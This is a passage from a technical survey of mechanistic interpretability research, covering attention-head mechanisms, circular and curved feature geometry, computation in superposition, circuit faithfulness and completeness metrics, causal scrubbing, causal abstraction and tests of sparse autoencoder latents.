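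The same study shows that a graph can miss the deciding step. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the latents that lead to the answer receive strong input from fairly generic latents on "banana", so it isn't clear why the answers differ. The difference lies in which attention heads carry the information. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Swapping a "yellow" latent for a "red" one in the queries of these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question.

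It is hard to find out which attention head carried an edge between two transcoder latents several layers apart, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the distance. One method therefore uses SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, the steps through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, which was the main advantage of transcoders. The method also explains attention scores but not the share of attention each token receives. A token can receive a large share because other tokens have low scores, and finding those cases still takes manual inspection.

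(There are other approaches. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to a token. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, offer a tool for viewing a head's behaviour over the full range of text, which helps because a head may do one job on the prompt under study and others elsewhere.)

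### Harm pressure

In November 2025, Goel and colleagues used these products to explain a failure in Haiku. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, Haiku did not refuse, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

A model that identified the right answer and always gave the other one would score near zero. A score of 48.1% is about what guessing would give, so something seems to have disrupted the choice rather than reversed it. Goel and colleagues first checked whether the harmful context changed what the model represents as true. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" latent was still more active on the right option, so the context mostly left that representation intact. The heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong option, which rules out a late layer flipping a correct selection.

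They traced the cause to a second product inside the same heads. On the query side is a latent they call "refuse and redirect", which normally fires when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Its product with "harm detection" latents on the key side is 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of latents. Its product with the "correct answer" latent is negligible.

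Extending the earlier made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the refusal latent is active at strength 1, the harm latent is active at 2.5 on the right option and 0.3 on the wrong one, and the weight factor is −1. The scores become 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 for the right option and 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 for the wrong one. The right option's share of attention falls from 88% to 45%, although the model's "correct answer" signal is unchanged. Setting the refusal latent to zero returns the share to 88%.

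In Haiku, negative steering on that one refusal latent restored accuracy to 93%. Steering it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, which is good evidence of an effect through attention that an ordinary attribution graph could not have shown.

This explanation is incomplete. If it were complete, suppressing the harm latent on the right option should also help, as it would in the example, but it did not do so consistently. Making the wrong option look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the harm signal may be spread over many latents and layers, and they found that reconstruction errors also interact with the refusal latent. They also do not know where the mechanism came from. The base model, which has not yet been trained to be an assistant, answers all 129 questions correctly under the same pressure.

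### Days of the week

The products above still assume that each latent stands for one property with its own direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) argues that some features need several dimensions. It calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be two features under this definition, because they are roughly independent. A dog's breed is also reducible, because only one breed applies at a time. A position on a circle is irreducible, because its two coordinates are usually both nonzero and knowing one almost determines the other.

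An SAE represents a circular feature poorly. Two latents could span the plane, but most points would then need both to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training tends to produce many latents instead, each pointing at a different part of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. They ranked 1,000 groups by their measure of irreducibility, and these three came 9th, 28th and 15th respectively.

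They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model that has the circles can't necessarily calculate with them.

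It is also unclear whether the weekday circle is really a circle. Engels and colleagues saw "very early on Monday" move the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the ring represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. It reproduced the shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases like "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. In prompts that ask for a time of day, steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

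In the ring of weekday activations, the space between Monday and Tuesday seems mostly empty. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activation stayed close to one day's direction and moved towards the centre of the ring, without entering the gap between the days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring consists of seven discrete states. They concede that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them, and they leave continuous properties such as colour for later work.

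This affects how badly an SAE misdescribes the model. If the model has seven states, seven latents describe them reasonably well, and the latents' activation strengths could even capture the movement towards the centre. Splitting a shape into separate latents is a bigger problem when the model acts on the whole shape at once.

### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of that. Haiku can predict where line breaks fall in text wrapped at a fixed width. To do so, it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and decide whether the next word fits, without being given any of these numbers in its input.

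Ten latents represent the number of characters so far in the line, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of its variation. The ten latents approximate this curve much as short straight pieces approximate a bend, with two or three active at a time. When they replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count, the model's line-break prediction changed.

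Attention heads compare the character count with the line width. In a simplified version, both are points on a unit circle, with one degree per character, so a count of 42 sits at 42° and a width of 50 at 50°. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when count and width are equal. If the head first rotates the count by 5°, the dot product is highest when the count is five short of the width, so the head attends to the previous newline just before the line of text runs out. The same rotation works for every width. This would not work if the numbers lay on a straight line, because the product of count and width would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the width.

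Several of Haiku's attention heads rotate the twisted curve by different amounts, and together they give a precise estimate of how many characters are left. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

The same step can be described in terms of latents. The largest product in one head paired a query latent for "the current count is 35–50" with a key latent for "the previous line was 40–60 characters long". Ten count latents and a similar number of width latents would give about a hundred such products, all correct, but none would describe a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax. The geometric description let them predict that the model would need more heads with other offsets, which would have been hard to guess from the list of products, and they found those heads.

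SAEs may divide such a curve in different ways. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a compact group of latents whose directions span the whole shape and many latents that each cover a small region. Haiku's counting latents are closer to the second kind. The division was not arbitrary, since dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way. However, individual latents are easy to misread. Dozens of the counting latents seemed to be vaguely about newlines until Gurnee and colleagues tested them on synthetic text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that automatic descriptions of position latents can also fail.

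### Computing with overlapping features

Researchers were able to find the line counter's geometry, but if a model computes in superposition, the individual steps may have no neuron or direction of their own. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how this could happen for a simple task. Each input feature is either 0 or 1, and the model must compute the logical AND of every pair, which is 1 only when both features are 1. One neuron can do this for one pair with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

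In this construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. The average output of all the neurons that read both feature 1 and feature 2 indicates whether both are active. Suppose there are 20 of these neurons. If features 1 and 2 are active, all 20 output 1 and the average is 1. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, the average should be 0, but if one of the 20 neurons also reads feature 3, it fires and the average is 0.05. This noise comes from features sharing neurons. It grows when more features are active together and shrinks as the layer gets wider.

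If the input features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed for all pairs grows only as about the square root of the number of features. Noise would accumulate over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that reduce it. A network of width d can then compute a deep logical circuit with about d^1.5 features at each step, as long as few are active at once.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a better construction and an upper limit. It shows that for a broad class of tasks, including computing a chosen list of ANDs, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. This is essentially because the weights must contain enough information to specify which ANDs the network computes, and an n × n matrix has only n² entries. The limit doesn't apply to computing every possible pair, because then there is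 nothing to specify. Adler and Shavit's construction comes close to the limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the construction's advantage over the d^1.5 result to the use of a threshold after each stage. With 4,096 neurons, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the d^1.5 result allows about 260,000 features and Adler and Shavit's allows about 17 million.

A model could store many more features than it could compute with, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions available to represent them can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

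How much noise is too much depends on what counts as success. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a single layer of ANDs that all read the same stored vector, in which features have random directions. If k features are active in d dimensions, the noise in one reading is about √(k/d), which is 0.07 for 20 active features and 4,096 dimensions. The sum of two readings should be 2 if both features are active and 1 if only one is. With a threshold of 1.5, any given pair will be wrong only about once in a few million cases. But with a million features, some 20 million pairs have exactly one active member, so a handful of outputs will be wrong on a typical input. Raising the threshold to 1.6 removes nearly all these errors, and it will rarely miss any of the 190 pairs in which both features are active.

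Li and colleagues show that when very few features are active, choosing the threshold well cuts the number of dimensions needed to a quarter. Requiring only that every output be right with high probability, rather than that the expected number of errors be close to zero, halves that number again. This helps because the ANDs share their inputs, so errors tend to come in rare bursts.

The work above describes what networks could do, and there is some evidence that small trained networks do it. Adler and Shavit cite later work in which one of their techniques emerged from ordinary training. Bhagat and colleagues argued in 2025 that another toy network, which seemed to compute more features than it had neurons, was probably not computing in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that such a network probably does compute in superposition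 if the training objective raises errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more than squaring does. Whether large language models work this way remains open, and Hänni and colleagues warn that real features may be neither binary nor sparse.

### Storage and computation

Hänni and colleagues show that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable from its neurons. A researcher could therefore find a direction for "feature 1 and feature 2" in such a layer even if no later part of the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues conclude that finding a concept in the activations is weak evidence that the model uses it, and that this applies to SAE latents too.

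The Apollo Research post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* generalizes this objection. An SAE learns whatever best explains the statistics of the activations. Those statistics partly reflect the data, so the SAE may learn features of the activations rather than the features the model uses in its computations. This is one reason some researchers propose decomposing the model's weights instead.

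*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model stores the months in a circle, but it finds the answer by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same base-10 addition that it uses for other tasks, and then converting 14 to February. The features that do the adding have periods of 2, 5 and 10, not the period of 12 that would be expected if the model moved around the circle. This is compatible with the patching results of Engels and colleagues, which show that models read the day or month from the circle but don't show that models calculate by moving around it.

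### How far correct predictions go

The main reply to these objections is that feature graphs still work on many prompts. Swapping the Texas latents for California ones produced "Sacramento", and steering a single latent undid most of the harm pressure. The line-counting study itself supports this reply. Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress using only probes and patching, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They found the right ones with the help of the latents, then predicted from the heads they identified that inserting "@@", a marker used in lists of code changes, would disrupt the model's counting. It did, while most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

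They regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, one of which is needlessly complicated. That seems fair for the line counter, where the list of products and the rotation agree, but it is less reassuring for the months. A graph with latents for "six", "August" and "February" would correctly predict that replacing August with September changes the answer to March, and so would a graph of a model that stepped around the circle. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to intervene on the intermediate sum, 14, but a dictionary trained to describe how months are stored may have no latent for it.

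## What does it mean for a set of features to be causally sufficient for a behaviour?

Suppose a latent for "August" is active whenever a model correctly works out that February comes six months after August. This correlation would hold even if no later part of the model used the latent. The latent is necessary if the model fails without it. It is sufficient, perhaps together with a few others, if they produce the answer without any contribution from the rest of the model.

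Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how necessity and sufficiency come apart. Components A and B feed a component C, which determines the output. On a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, A and B are both 1. On a corrupted prompt, which does not, both are 0. Now copy the value of A alone from one run into the other:

| | C = A OR B | C = A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the corrupted run | 1 OR 0 = 1, behaviour returns | 1 AND 0 = 0, no effect |
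| Corrupted A into the clean run | 0 OR 1 = 1, no effect | 0 AND 1 = 0, behaviour breaks |
| Conclusion about A | sufficient, not necessary | necessary, not sufficient |

If we only copy clean values into corrupted runs, we will therefore overlook A and B in the AND gate, and if we only copy corrupted values into clean runs, we will overlook them in the OR gate. Real models have approximations of both gates. One attention head may depend on an earlier one, as in an AND gate, or two heads may each be able to do the same job, as in an OR gate.

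A single successful patch shows sufficiency only in a weak sense. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Copying the neuron's clean value into a corrupted run restores "Prize" even though the head still copies the wrong word, because the clean value already incorporates the head's correct output. Similarly, copying the entire final activation would restore any answer without explaining how the model produced it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, uses "causally sufficient" in this weak sense to describe a patched activation that changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

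Researchers usually apply a stricter test to circuits. They run the clean prompt, ablate everything outside the circuit, and check whether the behaviour survives. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that copying the circuit's clean values into a corrupted run is a weaker test, because the information can still reach the output through connections outside the circuit.

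### Faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit does in this test. Let F(M) be the full model's score on the task, F(C) the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and F(∅) the score with everything ablated. Then

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

The score is often a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. The formula subtracts the ablated score because a fully ablated model may still give the right answer a slightly higher logit, and the circuit should get no credit for that.

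Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied how models read sentences that are ambiguous halfway through, and reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit of features in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer and so outperforms the model. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem, since a circuit with only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may seem complete. Measuring KL divergence instead penalises deviations in both directions, but it also captures differences unrelated to the task.

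### Completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed two further criteria while studying GPT-2 small. Their task used sentences that first mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, so they reported that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. (They didn't subtract an ablated score.)

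A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and needs only one of them to succeed. C₁ alone is then perfectly faithful, but an explanation that omits C₂ is wrong about the model. Wang and colleagues therefore require completeness: for every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small

where C \ K is the circuit with K removed. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond in the same way to the same damage. If success scores 1 and failure 0, removing all of C₁ leaves the proposed circuit with 0 and the model with 1, thanks to C₂. The gap of 1 exposes the omission.

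Minimality guards against the opposite fault, a circuit padded with irrelevant parts. For every component v, there should be some set K for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large

The set K accounts for redundancy. In a circuit with both C₁ and C₂, removing one component of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ still works, but that component becomes necessary once C₂ is removed.

There are too many subsets to test them all. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit's and the model's scores stayed close. But a search for the worst subsets found some with a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score, so the circuit is not complete. All its components passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original score. A smaller, cruder circuit was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, coming within 0.1 of the full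 model's score, but it was a worse explanation because it was easier to show that it was incomplete.

Other published circuits contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20% of the edges from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

### Later layers that compensate

Redundancy of this kind also occurs in trained models. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that normally do something else took over the copying. They suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer makes another compensate even in models trained without dropout.

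In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed such self-repair in several model families and sizes, on ordinary training text. The repair was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts, and it sometimes overcorrected. One cause is the rescaling step before the output, which amplifies what is left if removing a component shrinks the residual stream. Small sets of neurons also contribute.

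Self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, makes components look less necessary than they are. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components restore about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference lowers it by only 0.6, because later layers make up the other 1.4. Self-repair can also distort tests of sufficiency. A circuit that includes the backup heads instead of the name movers might keep most of the behaviour, although the intact model relies on the name movers.

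### Causal scrubbing

The criteria so far treat a circuit as a list of parts and don't test any claim about what each part does. Redwood Research's 2022 method, *Causal Scrubbing*, also tests those claims. For example, if a part computes only whether a number is greater than 3, then two inputs should be interchangeable for that part whenever both numbers are greater than 3 or neither is.

In Redwood Research's example, a model receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D whether at least one of them is. The third number and a further part, C, supposedly don't matter. The test works backwards from the output:

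1. Take a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). D should be true.
2. Pick a random input for which D should also be true, such as (2, 8, 1). For this input, A should be false and B true.
3. To compute A, pick an input for which A should be false, such as (1, 9, 4). Give A only the first number from it, and take the rest of A's input from a random example.
4. Do the same for B, with the second number of an input for which B should be true.
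5. Take C's value from a random input.
6. Compute D and the output from these values, and score the output against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

Researchers repeat this for many reference inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do as well as before, even after every replacement the hypothesis allows. If A also depended on the second number, the random values would lower the score.

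Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the normal model's performance and 0% is its performance with randomly shuffled answers, two combinations of claims recovered 88% and 84%, and all the claims together recovered 72%. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. Redwood also tested induction, the mechanism that finds an earlier "Aunt" and copies the "Sally" after it. In a two-layer model, the simple account of induction recovered only 35%. Allowing the head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with some other amendments, raised this to 86%.

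Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, and it may overrate a hypothesis that ignores inhibitory parts of the model. One of its developers later described its main contribution as negative results about interpretability, and doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy.

### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing swaps values that should be equivalent and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that swaps values that may differ and checks whether the behaviour changes in the specific way predicted. This approach starts from an algorithm people can understand and tests whether the network is a more detailed version of it.

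Their example is a network that receives two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, Y₁ for whether the first pair matches and Y₂ for whether the second does, and it outputs whether Y₁ equals Y₂. The test has four steps:

1. Propose an alignment, which assigns a set of neurons to each variable. Here the first four neurons of a layer might stand for Y₁ and the next four for Y₂.
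2. Choose a base input and a source input. Let the base be triangle–triangle, triangle–square, so Y₁ is true and Y₂ false. Let the source be square–triangle, triangle–triangle, so Y₁ is false and Y₂ true. The answer to each is "false".
3. In the algorithm, run the base input but give Y₁ its value from the source. Both variables are now false, so the answer becomes "true".
4. In the network, run the base input but copy the four Y₁ neurons from the source run. The network should now answer "true" as well.

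Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. One match is weak evidence when there are only two possible answers, but three shapes give 81 inputs, so each variable can be tested on 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs. Replacing Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the same reasoning, but there was no full algorithm to compare the model against.

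The alignment may also use directions in activation space, including SAE latents, instead of neurons. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers have to choose which alignments to test, and may miss a real structure if they choose the wrong ones. Geiger and colleagues describe a method that instead learns the alignment by rotating the activations until they fit the algorithm.

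### How much the score depends on the test

All these tests remove or replace something, and the choice of replacement affects what they measure. Zero ablation also deletes information that is the same for every prompt. Wang and colleagues avoided it because later parts of the model may rely on a component's average value. They instead used the component's average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which removes information about who is mentioned but keeps the information that a name should come next. Their circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 predicts one name over the other, but not how it predicts that a name comes next. Redwood Research prefers resampling, which uses the component's value on a random other input, because an average may be a value the component never takes. For example, a neuron that is always either 0 or 10 might have an average of 5.

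Miller and colleagues show that even the correct circuit depends on the choice of ablation method, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of the transformer's connections carries only the position of each token, which doesn't vary between inputs. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs to the circuit, whereas resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Earlier work had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods, all based on resampling, against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none had fully recovered it. All three were perfect when measured against the resampling circuit, with two of them adapted to ablate single connections.

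They also re-evaluated the indirect-object circuit, changing one aspect of the test at a time:

- **Nodes or edges.** Ablating a node changes what every later component receives, whereas ablating an edge changes it for only one. Wang and colleagues specified edges but tested nodes. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores, and the version closest to their actual hypothesis had a median well over 100%.
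- **Mean or resampling.** Resampling gave lower scores.
- **Token positions.** Ablating the other heads at every position, and not treating the circuit's heads as active only at particular ones, also lowered the scores.
- **Prompts.** The circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and also when the averages came from a larger set of sentences.
- **Order of averaging.** Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. On the real data, the second method also gave much higher results.

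Under some variants, the circuit scored above 100% or below 0%, compared with the published 87%. Scores on individual prompts varied even more, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. Zero and mean ablation measure different things, so their results should sometimes differ. A score that changes with the order of averaging or the number of sentences used for the mean is harder to defend. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that the choice of metric and of corrupted input can change the conclusions of a patching study. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

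### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should match their claims to the kind of evidence they have. They use the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

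| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new attempts to get around it |
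| Counterfactual: on one prompt that the model wrongly answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in this run | The change would work on other prompts |

On this view, an autointerp score is only associational evidence, because it measures how well a description predicts when a latent fires. Patching and ablation provide interventional evidence. If changing a set of components changes the behaviour, researchers have found one way to control it, but other sets might work equally well. The circuit's faithfulness of 0.8 would support the claim that its components recover 80% of the effect on the tested prompts under a stated kind of ablation, but not that they are the only set that could do so.

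Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the highest rung of the causal ladder, because it concerns what would have happened on a specific input without the component. A researcher can test this by rerunning the model on the same prompt with the component ablated, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. It is still difficult to decide what to hold fixed. If later layers are free to compensate, the component may look unnecessary. Freezing those layers prevents this, but the test then no longer describes how the model would really respond. Joshi and colleagues regard testing in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, as a practical step towards closing the gap.

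A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates". The study attributes this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and does not conclude that the findings themselves are unreliable.

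## Do features found by sparse autoencoders pass causal tests?

Most of the circuit tests described so far ablated or patched attention heads, which are part of the model itself. Sparse autoencoder latents come from a second network, whose training objective doesn't depend on how the language model uses them. Researchers have therefore tested whether a small set of latents is enough to produce a behaviour, and whether a single latent has the effect its description suggests.

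### Circuits made of latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents each on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, and treated each latent and each reconstruction error as a node. The task was subject–verb agreement, in which the model should prefer "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". A node's effect is how much the model's preference between the two verbs changes when the node's value from one prompt is patched into the other.

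Patching every latent separately would take far too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients:

effect ≈ gradient × (patched value − original value)

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every node at once. The resulting estimate of a patch's effect is good if the output changes linearly between the two values, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the output depends on a latent a through ReLU(1 − a), and patching changes a from 2 to 0. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at a = 2 is 0, so the estimate is also 0. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. In the example, half of these points lie where the slope is −1, so the average is −0.5 and the estimate is −0.5 × (0 − 2) = 1, which matches the actual change. In Pythia-70M, averaging mattered mainly for the first MLP block and the early residual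 stream, where the simpler estimate was too low.

They then kept the nodes with the largest estimated effects, set all the others to their average values, and measured faithfulness for circuits of different sizes. The test covered four sentence types, including harder ones like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. (They counted each coordinate of a component's output as a neuron, not only the hidden units of MLP blocks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues the opposite about neurons.) Ablating just a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed the model's performance, even with all the error nodes left in place, so the latents were necessary.

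It is more doubtful that the latents were sufficient, because the circuits also included error nodes. Each error node is a vector of 512 numbers that nobody can interpret, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing one with a single neuron is unfair. Their SAEs left 1–15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and faithfulness stayed well below its previous best however many latents the researchers kept. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

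Circuits small enough to read explain much less of the model's behavior. For sentences with a relative clause, Marks and colleagues annotated a circuit of 86 nodes by hand. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the start of the clause and help move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model uses it. The account is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

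They also tested whether people can use descriptions of latents to choose the right ones to ablate. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They judged 55 of the 67 latents in its circuit irrelevant to profession and ablated them. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Ablating the 55 latents with the largest measured effect on gender accuracy also gave 88.5%. That match is limited evidence for the descriptions, since any two choices of 55 latents out of 67 share at least 43. The overlap doesn't undermine the improvement itself, though, and the researchers couldn't attempt the same with neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable.

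### Changing one name in the activations

A good dictionary should also allow precise edits. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, where earlier work had already found the relevant attention heads. They compared SAEs with a supervised dictionary, which they built from three known attributes of each prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated subject (John) and which name comes first. The vector for "object = Mary" is the average activation over all prompts with that object, minus the average over all prompts. Turning Mary into Anna is then simple:

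edited activation = activation − u(object = Mary) + u(object = Anna)

Such an edit changes only two vectors. In more than 80% of cases, the model made the same prediction after the edit as it did when the activation was instead patched in from a prompt containing the other name.

Makelov and colleagues put the SAEs through three tests:

- **Sufficiency.** Replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and see how much of the logit difference survives.
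- **Necessity.** Remove the reconstruction and leave only the average and the error. If the SAE captured what matters, this should do as much damage as replacing the whole activation with its average.
- **Control.** Add or remove a few latents to bring the activation as close as possible to the one for the desired name, whatever those latents mean.

The last test doesn't penalise an SAE for using concepts that people wouldn't think of. SAEs trained only on prompts from the task reconstructed the activations significantly, but not disastrously, worse than the supervised dictionary. Up to six changes were enough to edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. SAEs trained on general web text, as is normal, did worse, often needing 32 or more changes for a clear effect, and the edits sometimes removed almost the whole reconstruction. As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues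 trained SAEs on the task with the dictionary directions fixed at their random starting values. These gave about as much control as the SAEs trained on web text.

Yet many of the latents could be described well in terms of the names and their positions. In the task-trained SAEs, keeping only the well-described latents often preserved much of the model's performance, and deleting them removed much of it. An SAE can therefore find meaningful latents that matter for a task without separating the attributes well enough for a small edit.

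One reason may be that SAE training favours large features over important ones. In one attention head's queries, the subject and the indirect object matter about equally, since ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Over a wide range of training settings, the SAEs consistently learned latents for individual indirect objects but found few for subjects. The supervised vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs learned more latents for subjects.

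Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, and they used the original ReLU design on a small model. Researchers have since released large public collections of SAEs with newer designs, including Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma models and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B. A later benchmark tested these collections against supervised methods on more tasks.

### Latents, neurons and supervised directions

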